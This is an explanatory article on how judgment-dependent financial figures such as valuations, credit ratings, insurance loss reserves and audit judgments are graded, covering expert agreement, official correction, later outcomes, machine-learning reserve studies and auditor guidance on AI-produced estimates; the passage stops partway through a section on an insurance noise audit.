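# Grading AI judgments behind financial numbers: accounting estimates, credit ratings and valuations

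## How a number can rest on judgment, and three ways to grade it

Many of the figures behind financial decisions are judgment-dependent numbers, which are estimates that can differ between two competent people who read the same documents. An insurer's reserve for unpaid claims, the credit rating of a bond and the appraised value of a company all rest on assumptions about the future, even though they look like measurements. Accountants, regulators and investors have spent decades working out how to tell good estimates from bad ones. They now face the same problem with software, since *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on language models can construct a complete valuation of a company.

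A short calculation shows where the judgment sits. In a discounted cash flow valuation (DCF), the analyst forecasts the cash that an asset will produce and converts it to a present value at a yearly rate, the discount rate. At 8%, for instance, 100 due in a year is worth 100/1.08, or about 93, today. If the asset pays 100 next year and the payment then grows at a constant rate for ever, the sum of all the discounted payments reduces to a simple formula:

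value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 8%, the value is 100/(0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667. Raising the discount rate by 1.5 percentage points, to 9.5%, cuts the value by a fifth, to 100/(0.095 − 0.02) = 1,333.

Nobody can look up the right discount rate. For a company, analysts usually use the weighted average cost of its debt and equity (WACC). Interest rates indicate the cost of debt fairly well, but analysts have to estimate the return that shareholders require using a model with debatable inputs, such as the extra return that investors expect for holding shares at all. A gap of 1.5 points is ordinary. Where Lu and colleagues had two professional models of the same company, the median difference in WACC was 1.47 points. The growth rate matters as much, because the formula divides by the difference between the discount rate and the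 growth rate. At a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the same asset is worth 2,000. A reader who sees only "1,667" can't tell how much the figure would change if someone else had picked the rates.

### Estimates, ratings and valuations

A company's managers make its accounting estimates, such as a bank's allowance for loans that will go bad, the yearly depreciation of a machine and the provision for repairs under warranty. Shareholders, lenders and regulators rely on these estimates, and outside auditors check them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use. Its *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* defines accounting estimates as "monetary amounts in financial statements that are subject to measurement uncertainty". The US audit regulator, the Public Company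 Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), states in its *AS 2501* definition that an estimate "generally involves subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty". Those subjective assumptions leave room for managers to lean towards the answer they would like. Staff guidance in the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns of this, and adds that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

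A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how able and willing a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the usual process. The borrower asks for a rating, an analyst studies the accounts and meets the management, and a committee reviews the analyst's recommendation and votes on a letter grade, from AAA down to D, which means default. In the most familiar business model, the borrower pays the fee. This creates a conflict of interest, which the agency tries to contain by keeping its commercial staff off the committee. Investors use ratings to screen bonds, bankers use them to help set prices, and businesses use them to judge whether a trading partner will pay. S&P's grades are relative, so an AA bond is considered less likely to default than a BBB bond, but S&P does not assign an exact probability to either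 grade. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* also describes its ratings as opinions of relative credit risk.

Analysts in investment banks and equity research value companies, and appraisers value buildings. Buyers, lenders, fund investors and courts act on these valuations. To value a company by DCF, an analyst typically rebuilds its financial statements from reported history, projects them several years ahead and discounts the resulting cash flows to reach a value per share. Lu and colleagues cite benchmarks of eight to ten hours for a human expert to do this. Much of the work has a checkable answer (the balance sheet must balance, for example), but the choice of growth rates, margins and discount rate does not.

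People have graded all these figures by checking whether experts agree with them, whether officials corrected them, and how they compare with later outcomes. Each method needs different evidence, and each can pass a bad judgment or fail a good one.

### Expert agreement

The quickest test is to ask other qualified people to judge the same case and see how close they come. It needs no waiting, and it works for questions that the future will never settle. To see what it measures, it helps to split error into two parts. Bias is an average error in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the relation between them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

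mean squared error = bias² + variance

Kahneman writes the last term as noise squared, taking noise to be the standard deviation of the judgments, which is the same thing.

Suppose a building is truly worth 100 and four appraisers value it at 104, 112, 96 and 108. Their errors are 4, 12, −4 and 8. The average error is 5, so the squared bias is 25. The four values lie 1 below, 7 above, 9 below and 3 above their own mean of 105, and the squares of those distances average 35. The squares of the original errors average 60, which is 25 + 35.

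The variance of 35 came from comparing the appraisers only with one another. An organisation can therefore measure its noise without knowing any right answers, and Kahneman recommends doing so by giving the same realistic case to a set of interchangeable employees. Measuring the bias of 5, however, requires the true value. If all four appraisers had written 120, they would have agreed perfectly and each would have been 20 too high. Grading by agreement cannot detect a mistake that the whole profession shares, and it gives the lowest mark to a newcomer who alone avoids that mistake.

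When experts sort cases into categories, they agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two judges, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. Suppose two auditors review the same 100 estimates, each accepts 90 and rejects 10, and they agree on 84. Auditors who accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the estimates. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had accepted half the estimates, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

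Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges, missing data and numerical scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within cases to the disagreement expected if the judgments were shuffled among the cases. For amounts of money, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. If two appraisers value three buildings at 10 and 12, 20 and 18, and 30 and 32 million, they differ by 2 million each time, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six values is about 165, which makes alpha about 0.98. If the buildings are more alike, with values of 20 and 22, 21 and 19, and 22 and 24 million, the appraisers still differ by 2 million each time, but the expected disagreement drops to about 6.1 and alpha to about 0.35. A high alpha may therefore reflect large differences between the cases as much as careful experts,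 so it helps to ask for the raw differences as well.

### Official correction

Sometimes an authority, an auditor or the company itself declares a published figure wrong. In accounting, a large miss alone does not make an estimate an error. The IASB calls a wrong figure a "prior period error" only if the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information that was available when the accounts came out and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain. The company then corrects the old accounts in a restatement. A revision based on new information or more experience is a change in estimate, which the company records in the current and later years without changing the old accounts.

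Suppose a manufacturer sets aside 5 million for warranty repairs and ends up paying 8 million. If a part began to fail in a way no one could have foreseen, the extra 3 million is a change in estimate. If the company's own test reports had already shown the failure rate and the finance department ignored them, it is an error. This method comes closest of the three to grading the judgment itself, because it depends on what the company knew or should have known at the time.

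Grading estimates by whether companies later correct them can miss errors, because somebody has to find the error and it has to be material, meaning large enough to influence the people who use the accounts. An estimate that nobody has corrected may be sound, lucky or unexamined. A figure at the optimistic end of what is reasonable usually won't be corrected either, even if the company chooses that end every year. The method is weaker still outside accounting. Rating agencies change their ratings as conditions change, so a downgrade, like a change in estimate, doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier rating was a mistake.

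### Later outcome

One way to grade a judgment is to compare it with the outcome, such as the claims that come in, whether the borrower repays or defaults, or the price the building sells for. Outcomes don't depend on professional opinion, so they can reveal a bias that every expert shares, but they are also partly due to luck.

Suppose a lawsuit has a 30% chance of costing a company 10 million and otherwise costs nothing. A careful analyst who knows the odds writes down the average cost, 3 million, which is certain to be wrong by either 3 million or 7 million. A colleague who never opened the file writes down zero and has a 70% chance of being exactly right.

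Over many such cases, the careful analyst's estimate of 3 has a mean squared error of 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21, lower than the 0.3 × 10² = 30 for the colleague's estimate of zero. Both scores include 21 for the scatter of the outcomes themselves, which no skill can remove, and the colleague's other 9 is squared bias. With a hundred independent lawsuits of this kind, the total cost would land between roughly 210 and 390 million about 95% of the time, much closer to the analyst's 300 million than to the colleague's zero. That range depends on the lawsuits being independent. A recession can push thousands of borrowers into default at once, and then thousands of outcomes may carry little more information about the quality of the forecasts than a handful would.

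People find it hard to judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students had the same facts in both versions, but their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The sample was tiny, but a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the effect again. Auditors show a similar bias. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, describes work by Brazel and colleagues (2015) in which superiors marked down staff for pursuing a suspicious inconsistency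 that turned out to have an innocent explanation, even when the superiors had approved the extra work.

Outcomes can still be evidence about a single decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who cannot see what the decision-maker knew can properly use the outcome to infer it, and that this matters most when the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. A company whose reserve proves far too low may have had bad luck, but an outsider has reason to ask what the company knew when it set the reserve.

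### Grading probabilities

When the judgment is a probability, such as the chance that a loan will default, it can be graded separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about one in ten of the loans given a 10% chance of default should default. Discrimination means that the forecaster ranks riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the absolute probabilities. A common measure of discrimination is the Gini ratio, which runs from 0 for random order to 1 for perfect order.

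The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 100 loans are split into a group of 20, of which 8 default, and a group of 80, of which 2 default.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of default | Calibrated? | Ranks the groups correctly? | Brier score |
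|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every loan | Yes | No | 0.090 |
| B | 40% for the 20, 2.5% for the 80 | Yes | Yes | 0.068 |
| C | 80% for the 20, 30% for the 80 | No | Yes | 0.160 |

Forecaster A gets the overall rate right but doesn't help a lender choose between borrowers. C ranks borrowers as well as B does, but a bank that based its loss allowance on C's figures would set aside money for 40 defaults when only 10 occur. Agencies present their ratings as relative opinions, so discrimination is the fairer test of a rating. An allowance for loan losses needs calibration because it is an amount of money.

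The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale commonly used today.) In 85 real forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, and on only half of those when the forecaster had put it at 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones but was far too confident when predicting rain.

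### Selective outcomes

All these scores depend on eventually knowing how each case turned out, which the original decision often prevents. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an appraiser can compare a valuation with a sale price only if the building sells. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

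The distortion can be large. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and sees 30 defaults, a rate of 5%. If 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the rate among all applicants is 13%. A model that gave every applicant a 5% chance of default would look perfectly calibrated on the bank's records. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overstates how well it will perform on all applicants.

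How far statistics can correct this depends on why the bank rejected people. If it used only information that is in the data, analysts can give more weight to the accepted applicants who most resemble the rejected ones. But loan officers sometimes overrule the model because of something the data leave out, such as a court judgment for unpaid debt. Accepted applicants are then safer than rejected ones who look identical in the data, and reweighting cannot fully correct for the difference. The same problem arises when AI systems are tested in any field where people now make the decisions. The data for testing a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Kozodoi and colleagues got around the problem with a rare set of loans that a lender had approved at random. Few lenders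 will pay for such a sample, since it means lending to people they would normally refuse.

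## Insurance reserves and other estimates checked by later payments

A motor insurer that closes its books in December knows what premiums it collected during the year, but not what the year's accidents will cost. Some injured drivers are still in treatment, some claims are waiting for a court, and some people have yet to report their accident at all. The insurer therefore estimates the total cost, subtracts what it has already paid and records the rest as a liability, the loss reserve:

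loss reserve = estimated total cost of claims − payments so far

Reserves, including the cost of handling claims, make up about two-thirds of the average US property and casualty insurer's liabilities, according to research cited in *Machine learning improves accounting estimates* (Ding, Lev, Peng and colleagues, 2020). Nobody can check a reserve on the day the insurer sets it, but the insurer eventually pays the claims, and US insurers have to publish how their reserves compare with those payments.

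### Setting the reserve

The most widely used method is the chain ladder, which assumes that payments on recent accidents will grow in the same proportions as payments on earlier ones. Suppose an insurer has paid these amounts, in millions, on accidents that happened in each of three years:

| Accident year | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 80 | 88 |
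| 2024 | 60 | 96 | |
| 2025 | 70 | | |

Total payments on the 2023 and 2024 accidents grew from 110 million to 176 million in the second year after each accident year began, a factor of 1.6. Total payments on the 2023 accidents grew from 80 million to 88 million in the third year, a factor of 1.1. If nothing remains to pay after three years, the 2025 accidents will cost 70 × 1.6 × 1.1 = 123.2 million. The insurer has paid 70 million of that, so it needs a reserve of 53.2 million.

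Actuaries seldom use the calculated factors unchanged. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026) describes how they drop a factor that reflects a freak event, give more weight to recent years, smooth a jagged pattern or move it towards an industry benchmark. They also adjust the pattern when they know the claims department has begun to settle claims faster or slower. Each change alters the reserve. If the actuary in the example believes that settlement has sped up and lowers the factor from 1.6 to 1.5, the reserve for 2025 falls by 14%, to 45.5 million.

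Marais and Grove separate adjustments that reinterpret past data from adjustments that predict a change. An insurer can test the first kind immediately by hiding the latest payments, fitting the method to the older ones and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. Past data can't confirm that the future will be different, so the insurer can test the second kind only once the claims come in. Even then, it may be hard to learn from the result, because insurers usually record the adjusted factors without the reasoning behind them.

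### The run-off table

US insurers report to state regulators every year, and a part of the filing called Schedule P sets out ten accident years at a time. For each one it shows how much the insurer has paid and what it now thinks the total will be. Below is an invented accident year, in millions:

| End of year | Paid during the year | Paid so far | Estimated total cost | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
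| 2020 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 2021 | 28 | 68 | 104 | 36 |
| 2022 | 18 | 86 | 109 | 23 |
| 2023 | 12 | 98 | 111 | 13 |
| 2024 | 8 | 106 | 112 | 6 |
| 2025 | 6 | 112 | 112 | 0 |

The insurer's first estimate of 100 million was 12 million too low, or 11% of the final cost. But the insurer had already paid 40 million by then, so only the 60 million reserve was in doubt. It went on to pay another 72 million, so the reserve fell short by 20% of its own size. Comparisons between insurers therefore depend on whether errors are measured against the total cost or the reserve. Ding and colleagues reproduce a filing in which National Lloyds Insurance Company first estimated the cost of its 2007 accidents at $24.23 million, then raised it to $24.33 million a year later. The revision was 0.4% of the total but 3.6% of the reserve.

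If each estimate used everything the insurer knew, the direction of one revision would not help predict the direction of the next. In the table the estimate rises four times in a row, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if rises and falls were equally likely. Similar runs of increases in many accident years would suggest that the insurer was slow to admit bad news, or that a single unexpected development had raised the estimates for all those years.

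Researchers can get these tables easily. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) points to a public set from the Casualty Actuarial Society, including a 2025 version with more accident years.

### What the revisions reveal about managers

Ding and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that US insurers reserved too much more often than too little. Anderson found that insurers over-reserved heavily in the 1950s but gradually shifted to slight under-reserving by 1964. Bierens and Bradford found over-reserving again for 1983 to 1993, as did Grace and Leverty for 1989 to 2002, with large differences between firms.

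Managers can have reasons to set reserves too high or too low. A higher reserve lowers this year's taxable profit. A lower one can turn a small loss into a small profit, or make a weak insurer look adequately capitalised to regulators. Regulators watch a set of solvency ratios and step in when too many fall outside the usual range. Managers who want steady earnings can add to reserves in good years and draw on them in bad ones.

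Ding and colleagues examined 8,247 first estimates for accidents from 2006 to 2008. They subtracted the actual cost from the managers' estimate, divided the difference by the insurer's total assets, and tested whether this error varied with each motive. Insurers with more income to shelter from tax over-reserved more. Other things equal, insurers with at least one solvency ratio outside the usual range set their estimates lower by 0.3% of assets, and those reporting very small profits set theirs lower by 0.5% of assets. Both effects are sizeable compared with the managers' average miss of 1.2% of assets. A more direct measure of earnings smoothing, based on profitability over the previous three years, showed no clear link.

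Together, the motives and control variables explained only about 2% of the variation in managers' errors. The pattern is therefore good evidence that incentives shift reserves on average, but very weak evidence about any one insurer whose reserve turned out wrong.

### Machine learning against the managers

In their 2020 paper, Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether statistical models could have made better first estimates than the managers did. They collected filings for 1996 to 2017, which gave 32,939 combinations of insurer, year and line of business. They gave the models facts known at the end of the accident year, such as premiums, payments to date, the number of open claims, the insurer's size, inflation and economic growth. The models then predicted the total that the insurer would pay on that year's accidents over ten years.

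They compared linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees built on different subsets of the variables, did best in four of the five lines, and linear regression did best in homeowners' insurance. They trained on accident years 1996 to 2005 and tested on 2006, then added a year of training data to test on 2007, and another to test on 2008. They built two versions of each model, one with the managers' own estimate as an input and one without.

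For Sentry Select Insurance Company's private car business in 2007, for instance, the managers expected losses of 43.7 million dollars, and actual losses were 39.8 million. The model predicted 41.0 million without the managers' estimate and 39.0 million with it. The table gives the reduction in average absolute error for each line. A minus sign means the model did worse than the managers.

| Line of business | Share of ten-year payments made in the accident year | Model alone: 2006, 2007, 2008 | Model plus managers' estimate: 2006, 2007, 2008 |
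|---|---|---|---|
| Private car liability | 41% | 10%, 11%, 20% | 13%, 19%, 18% |
| Commercial vehicle liability | 25% | 4%, 7%, 24% | 10%, 11%, 23% |
| Workers' compensation | 25% | 59%, 58%, 27% | 63%, 60%, 29% |
| Commercial multi-peril | 45% | 26%, 16%, −26% | 36%, 20%, −12% |
| Homeowners and farmowners | 73% | −76%, −48%, −43% | −15%, −15%, −1% |

The managers' estimates were more accurate than the model's in homeowners' insurance. By December, managers have paid most of the year's claims in this line, and they know which of the remaining claims come from a storm and which from an injury. The filings don't make that distinction. The managers were also more accurate in commercial multi-peril (packages that cover a business against several risks) in 2008, when, the paper suggests, the financial crisis disrupted payment patterns.

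The managers' figures still contained useful information, since adding them improved the model in most of the tests. The model mainly reduced bias. Across all five lines, managers overestimated by an average of 0.39% of assets, and the model alone by 0.14%. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, fell much less, from 1.20% to 1.10%.

The paper reports that the model's errors, unlike the managers', had no significant link to the motives for misreporting. This is true only of links in the expected direction. For the model's errors, the coefficient on the tax measure was −0.048 with a standard error of 0.021, so the model tended to estimate too low for the firms whose managers tended to estimate too high.

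There are several reasons not to treat these results as a fair comparison between the models and the managers. The models learned from outcomes that nobody had when the managers made their estimates. Ten years of payments on 2005 accidents were complete only in the 2014 filing, so an insurer working at the end of 2006 could have trained a model on full outcomes only for accidents up to 1997.

The ten-year cut-off may also make the model look better than it is in workers' compensation, the line with the largest gain. An insurer may pay for a badly injured worker's care for decades, and the managers have to reserve for all of it. Their average estimate in that line was 16% above ten years of payments, and some of that gap could be money still to be paid. Ding and colleagues reran the analysis using the managers' own estimate after ten years instead of the payments, and report that their main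 conclusions held.

The sample also includes only insurers that were still active in 2017. An insurer that collapsed before then because it reserved too little would be missing, which is another form of the selective-outcomes problem. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026), a study of insurance pricing that uses the same data, started with 157 commercial vehicle insurers and similarly excluded 41 because they lacked a complete ten-year record.

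Finally, the score penalizes a reserve that is 5 million too high as much as one that is 5 million too low, though policyholders and regulators would usually prefer the higher one. Some of what the paper counts as managers' error may be deliberate caution, although the rules ask for management's best estimate.

### Reserves and warranties since 2020

Ding and colleagues called for similar tests on other estimates, including warranties. *Warranty Provisions* reports one, using the internal records of a large European manufacturer. Machine learning models estimated individual warranty obligations more accurately than the company's experts did, and their advantage grew when the researchers added the obligations up by type of product. Interviews and an analysis of the models traced the experts' larger errors to treating unlike products as one group and anchoring on historical cost. Internal records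 are better than public filings for working out why people erred, but these cover only one firm.

Recent research on insurance reserves has moved from yearly totals to single claims. Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*, rearrange the chain ladder so that it projects each claim straight from its latest known state to its final cost. A neural network can then take in other details about the claim. They present their test on real claims as a small proof of concept. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) compares two common kinds of neural network that learn from individual payments and the claim handler's running estimate of each claim's cost. According to *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), a follow-up to Richman and Wüthrich's paper, reserving claim by claim is not yet established in practice.

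These are all prediction models built for one task. So far, the evidence on language models comes from test questions, not run-off records. *INS-ActBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, found that the best commercial models beat human actuaries on standardised knowledge questions but did worse at reasoning through cases and at practical work with tools. Choosing a development factor for a changing book of business is closer to reasoning through a case than to answering a standardised question.

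### How auditors use hindsight

Auditing standards require a check similar to the run-off table in every audit. International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540) requires the auditor to review how last year's estimates turned out, or how management has since revised them. In the United States, the PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, which works alongside its standard on estimates, AS 2501, requires the auditor to compare the prior year's significant estimates with actual results and consider whether the differences suggest that management is biased.

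The review mainly helps the auditor assess current estimates. An auditor who finds that an insurer's first estimates were too low in five years out of six has reason to test this year's more closely. ISA 540 states that the review is not meant to call into question earlier judgments that were appropriate on the information available at the time. The accounting rules also distinguish an error from a change in estimate, so a gap between estimate and outcome does not by itself prove a misstatement. The run-off table does not show whether the 12 million shortfall came from a court ruling in 2022 or from serious injuries that the claims department's files already described in December 2020, so the auditor has to check the files.

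Later payments provide the least evidence about the estimates that most need checking. One year after the accidents, insurers in Ding and colleagues' sample had made, on average, only about half of their ten-year payments on commercial vehicle liability. An auditor checking management's first estimate at that point has to compare it mostly with management's second estimate. If management was too optimistic both times, the first estimate will appear to have been right.

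The review is only one source of evidence. According to PCAOB staff guidance, AS 2501 allows the auditor to test the company's own process, develop an independent estimate, or examine what happened between the balance sheet date and the end of the audit. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could supply the independent estimate, and that auditors could look more closely at management's figure when the two differ widely.

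### When AI produced the estimate

O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that companies have begun to use AI for the estimates themselves. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, responded with a practice aid for auditors.

Under the aid, auditors should find out early in the engagement how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting, whether directly in the accounting or indirectly through other departments (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). They should distinguish AI from ordinary automation, because the risks may differ, and review the company's internal controls. They should also consider bad data, faults in the model, invented output, results that nobody can explain, and bias. For a reserve, that might mean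 checking whether the system learned from a complete set of claims and whether anyone at the insurer can explain why its figure changed since last year.

Umesh (2026), in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*, lists auditing expertise, knowledge of AI, data skills and specialist support among the things an audit team may need. Under the guidance, the partner in charge should understand each AI tool that the auditors themselves use and confirm that the firm has approved it. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion.

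The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of material misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. This is the guidance an auditor would most need when auditing a reserve estimated by AI. Until it is published, the existing standards on estimates apply whether a person or an AI produced the number.

### Inflation, court rulings and slow payment

When claims take longer to pay, conditions have more time to change. Suppose an insurer holds 50 million to cover five equal yearly payments, and the cost of claims then rises by 5% a year more than anyone expected. The payments come to 58 million, so the reserve is 16% short. If all 50 million had been due within one year, the reserve would have been 5% short. An insurer that pays claims slowly can therefore look much worse than one that pays them quickly, even if both made the same inflation forecast.

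A surprise of this kind also affects every unsettled accident year at once, so ten years of under-reserving in Schedule P may result from a single court ruling. Comparing an insurer with others in the same line and state helps, because they all faced the same ruling, but the comparison can't show whether the whole industry should have anticipated it.

The hardest problem to fix with statistics is that the people who set the reserve also influence the payments. In *Strategic Claim Payment Delays?*, Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues (2025) found that US insurers pay claims more slowly after a year of heavy losses. A backlog of work might explain that, so they tested whether catastrophe losses slowed payments in other lines, which mostly have separate claims staff. An insurer that moved from the lowest tenth to the highest tenth for catastrophe losses, relative to premiums, paid 2.73%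 less of its losses in those other lines within the year. Insurers with less capital or less ready cash took longer to pay. Jotikasthira and colleagues do not determine whether any of this is delay in the legal sense.

When an insurer pays claims more slowly, projecting costs from payments alone can understate them. In the chain ladder example, suppose the insurer had held back 5 million of the 70 million it paid on 2025 accidents. The method would multiply 65 million by 1.6 and 1.1 and predict a total cost of 114.4 million instead of 123.2 million. The insurer would then set a smaller reserve even though the delay left it owing more.

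Delay mostly changes when insurers pay, so a long enough wait corrects for it, but denying claims changes the final cost. Jotikasthira and colleagues found that financially weaker insurers deny more claims, and that insurers deny more after losses in unrelated lines. An insurer that reserves 60 million and then disputes claims until it has paid exactly 60 million will show no error in Schedule P.

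## Giving the same case to many experts: auditors, underwriters and ESG raters

An insurer's later payments show how good its reserves were, though the insurer can influence them somewhat. Many financial judgments never get such a check. When an underwriter quotes a premium of $12,000 and the customer accepts, the year's claims on that one policy depend mostly on luck, so nobody learns whether $10,000 or $15,000 would have been a better price. An auditor who rates a client's payroll controls as strong may never find out whether a thief could have got past them. Researchers can still learn something by giving the same file to many professionals and measuring how much their answers differ.

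Customers sometimes run this test by accident. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes one who sent the same application to two offices of a global financial services firm. The offices quoted very different prices, and the customer went to a competitor.

Kahneman and colleagues tested how consistently employees at two financial organisations judged the same cases. Managers wrote several realistic case files, and employees assessed them on a single day so that details couldn't leak. Each employee put a dollar amount on two to four cases, as in normal work. The researchers did not say that they were studying consistency, because employees who knew might have compared answers.

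The judgments also have to be independent. The book *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a school admissions office where the second reader of each application could see the first reader's ratings. The office had once hidden them, but stopped because the readers disagreed so often. The readers presumably agreed more after the change, but their agreement no longer showed that they had reached the same judgment independently.

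### Auditors rating internal controls

Accounting researchers were using this design by the 1970s. Internal controls are a company's procedures for preventing and catching errors and fraud, such as having one person approve a payment and another make it. Auditors assess these controls early because they can check fewer transactions when the controls are strong. *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974) gave 63 practising auditors 32 invented cases about a company's payroll. Each case listed yes-or-no answers to six questions, such as whether the people who prepare the payroll are separate from those who pay the staff. The auditors rated the controls in each case on a six-point scale.

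Ashton then calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of auditors. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. The average across pairs was about 0.70. The auditors rated the same cases again 6 to 13 weeks later, and the correlation between an auditor's old and new ratings averaged about 0.81.

If two auditors followed the same rule, but each applied it as inconsistently as Ashton's auditors did, their ratings would correlate at about 0.81. Dividing the actual correlation between auditors, 0.70, by 0.81 gives 0.86, an estimate of how closely their underlying rules matched. Much of the disagreement between auditors therefore came from inconsistency within each auditor's own ratings over two months.

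In *Descriptive Modeling of Auditors' Internal Control Judgments*, Ashton and Brown (1980) used eight questions instead of six and found similar agreement, with an average correlation of about 0.67 among 31 auditors. In *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning*, Joyce (1976) asked 35 auditors how many hours they would spend on different parts of an audit of customer debts. Their plans correlated at only about 0.37. Auditors who broadly agree on how strong a client's controls are may still disagree about how much work to do.

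A correlation between auditors can't detect that one of them is always stricter. If one auditor rates five cases 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a colleague rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same rating. The book *Noise* calls this level noise, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The book uses pattern noise for differences over particular cases, and occasion noise for one person's changes of mind, which Ashton's repeat session measured.

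The cases were also simpler than an audit. Ashton's auditors received the six answers in print, whereas auditors at work have to find out for themselves whether the person who prepares the payroll also hands out the pay. Two auditors might ask different people and get different answers, so auditors probably agree less in practice than they did in the experiment.

### From agreement to accuracy

Ashton had no correct ratings to compare with, because the companies were invented. In *Expert Judgment*, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn (1974) gave the standard reason for caring about agreement anyway. If two experts measure the same thing and get different answers, at least one of them is wrong. An expert who gives different answers to the same case on different days is also wrong at least once. Agreement and consistency are therefore necessary for expertise but don't prove it. Einhorn illustrated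 the argument with pathologists reading biopsy slides.

If two auditors are equally accurate and make independent errors, we can estimate their accuracy from how closely they agree. Each auditor's ratings have the same correlation, r, with the true strength of the controls, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is r × r. A correlation of 0.70 between the auditors therefore implies an accuracy of √0.70, or about 0.84, and a correlation of 0.37 implies an accuracy of only about 0.61.

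If the errors may be related in any way at all, the accuracy still has an upper limit:

r ≤ √((1 + agreement) / 2)

This gives 0.92 when agreement is 0.70, and 0.83 when it is 0.37. There is no useful lower limit, because auditors who share an error can agree perfectly.

People who trained in the same firms and read the same manuals are unlikely to make independent errors. Kahneman and colleagues point out that most professionals rarely get quick feedback on their mistakes, so they learn to make judgments by hearing managers and colleagues explain and criticise. Learning this way can spread errors as easily as insights. In Ashton's experiment, the questions about separation of duties explained about half of the variation in auditors' ratings. If most payroll thefts involved two employees working together, separation would protect a company less than the auditors assumed, and nearly all of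 them would overrate the same companies.

Outside finance, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' estimates with the true values and found that panels whose members agreed more did not perform better. This doesn't contradict Einhorn, who treated agreement only as a necessary condition, but it is a reason not to rank panels by how well their members agree.

Choosing the experts raises a similar difficulty. In the interview *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman expressed interest in "respect-experts", people whom others recognise as experts although no objective feedback supports their reputation. A researcher who fills a panel with the most respected people in a field may be selecting for confidence or seniority. Where possible, it would be better to test the panel first on cases with known answers.

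### The insurance noise audit

The best-known test of this kind in finance took place at an insurance company. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call it a noise audit. Executives wrote detailed descriptions of five representative cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. The insurer has to set aside the cost the adjuster predicts, so disagreement between adjusters affects its reserves. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing the purpose of the test.

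For each pair of employees who had assessed the same case, the researchers calculated the difference between their two figures as a percentage of the pair's average. If two underwriters quote $9,500 and $10,500, the difference is $1,000, or 10% of the $10,000 average. Most of the company's executives expected 10% or less. The researchers also asked 828 executives from a variety of industries, whose median answer was 10%.

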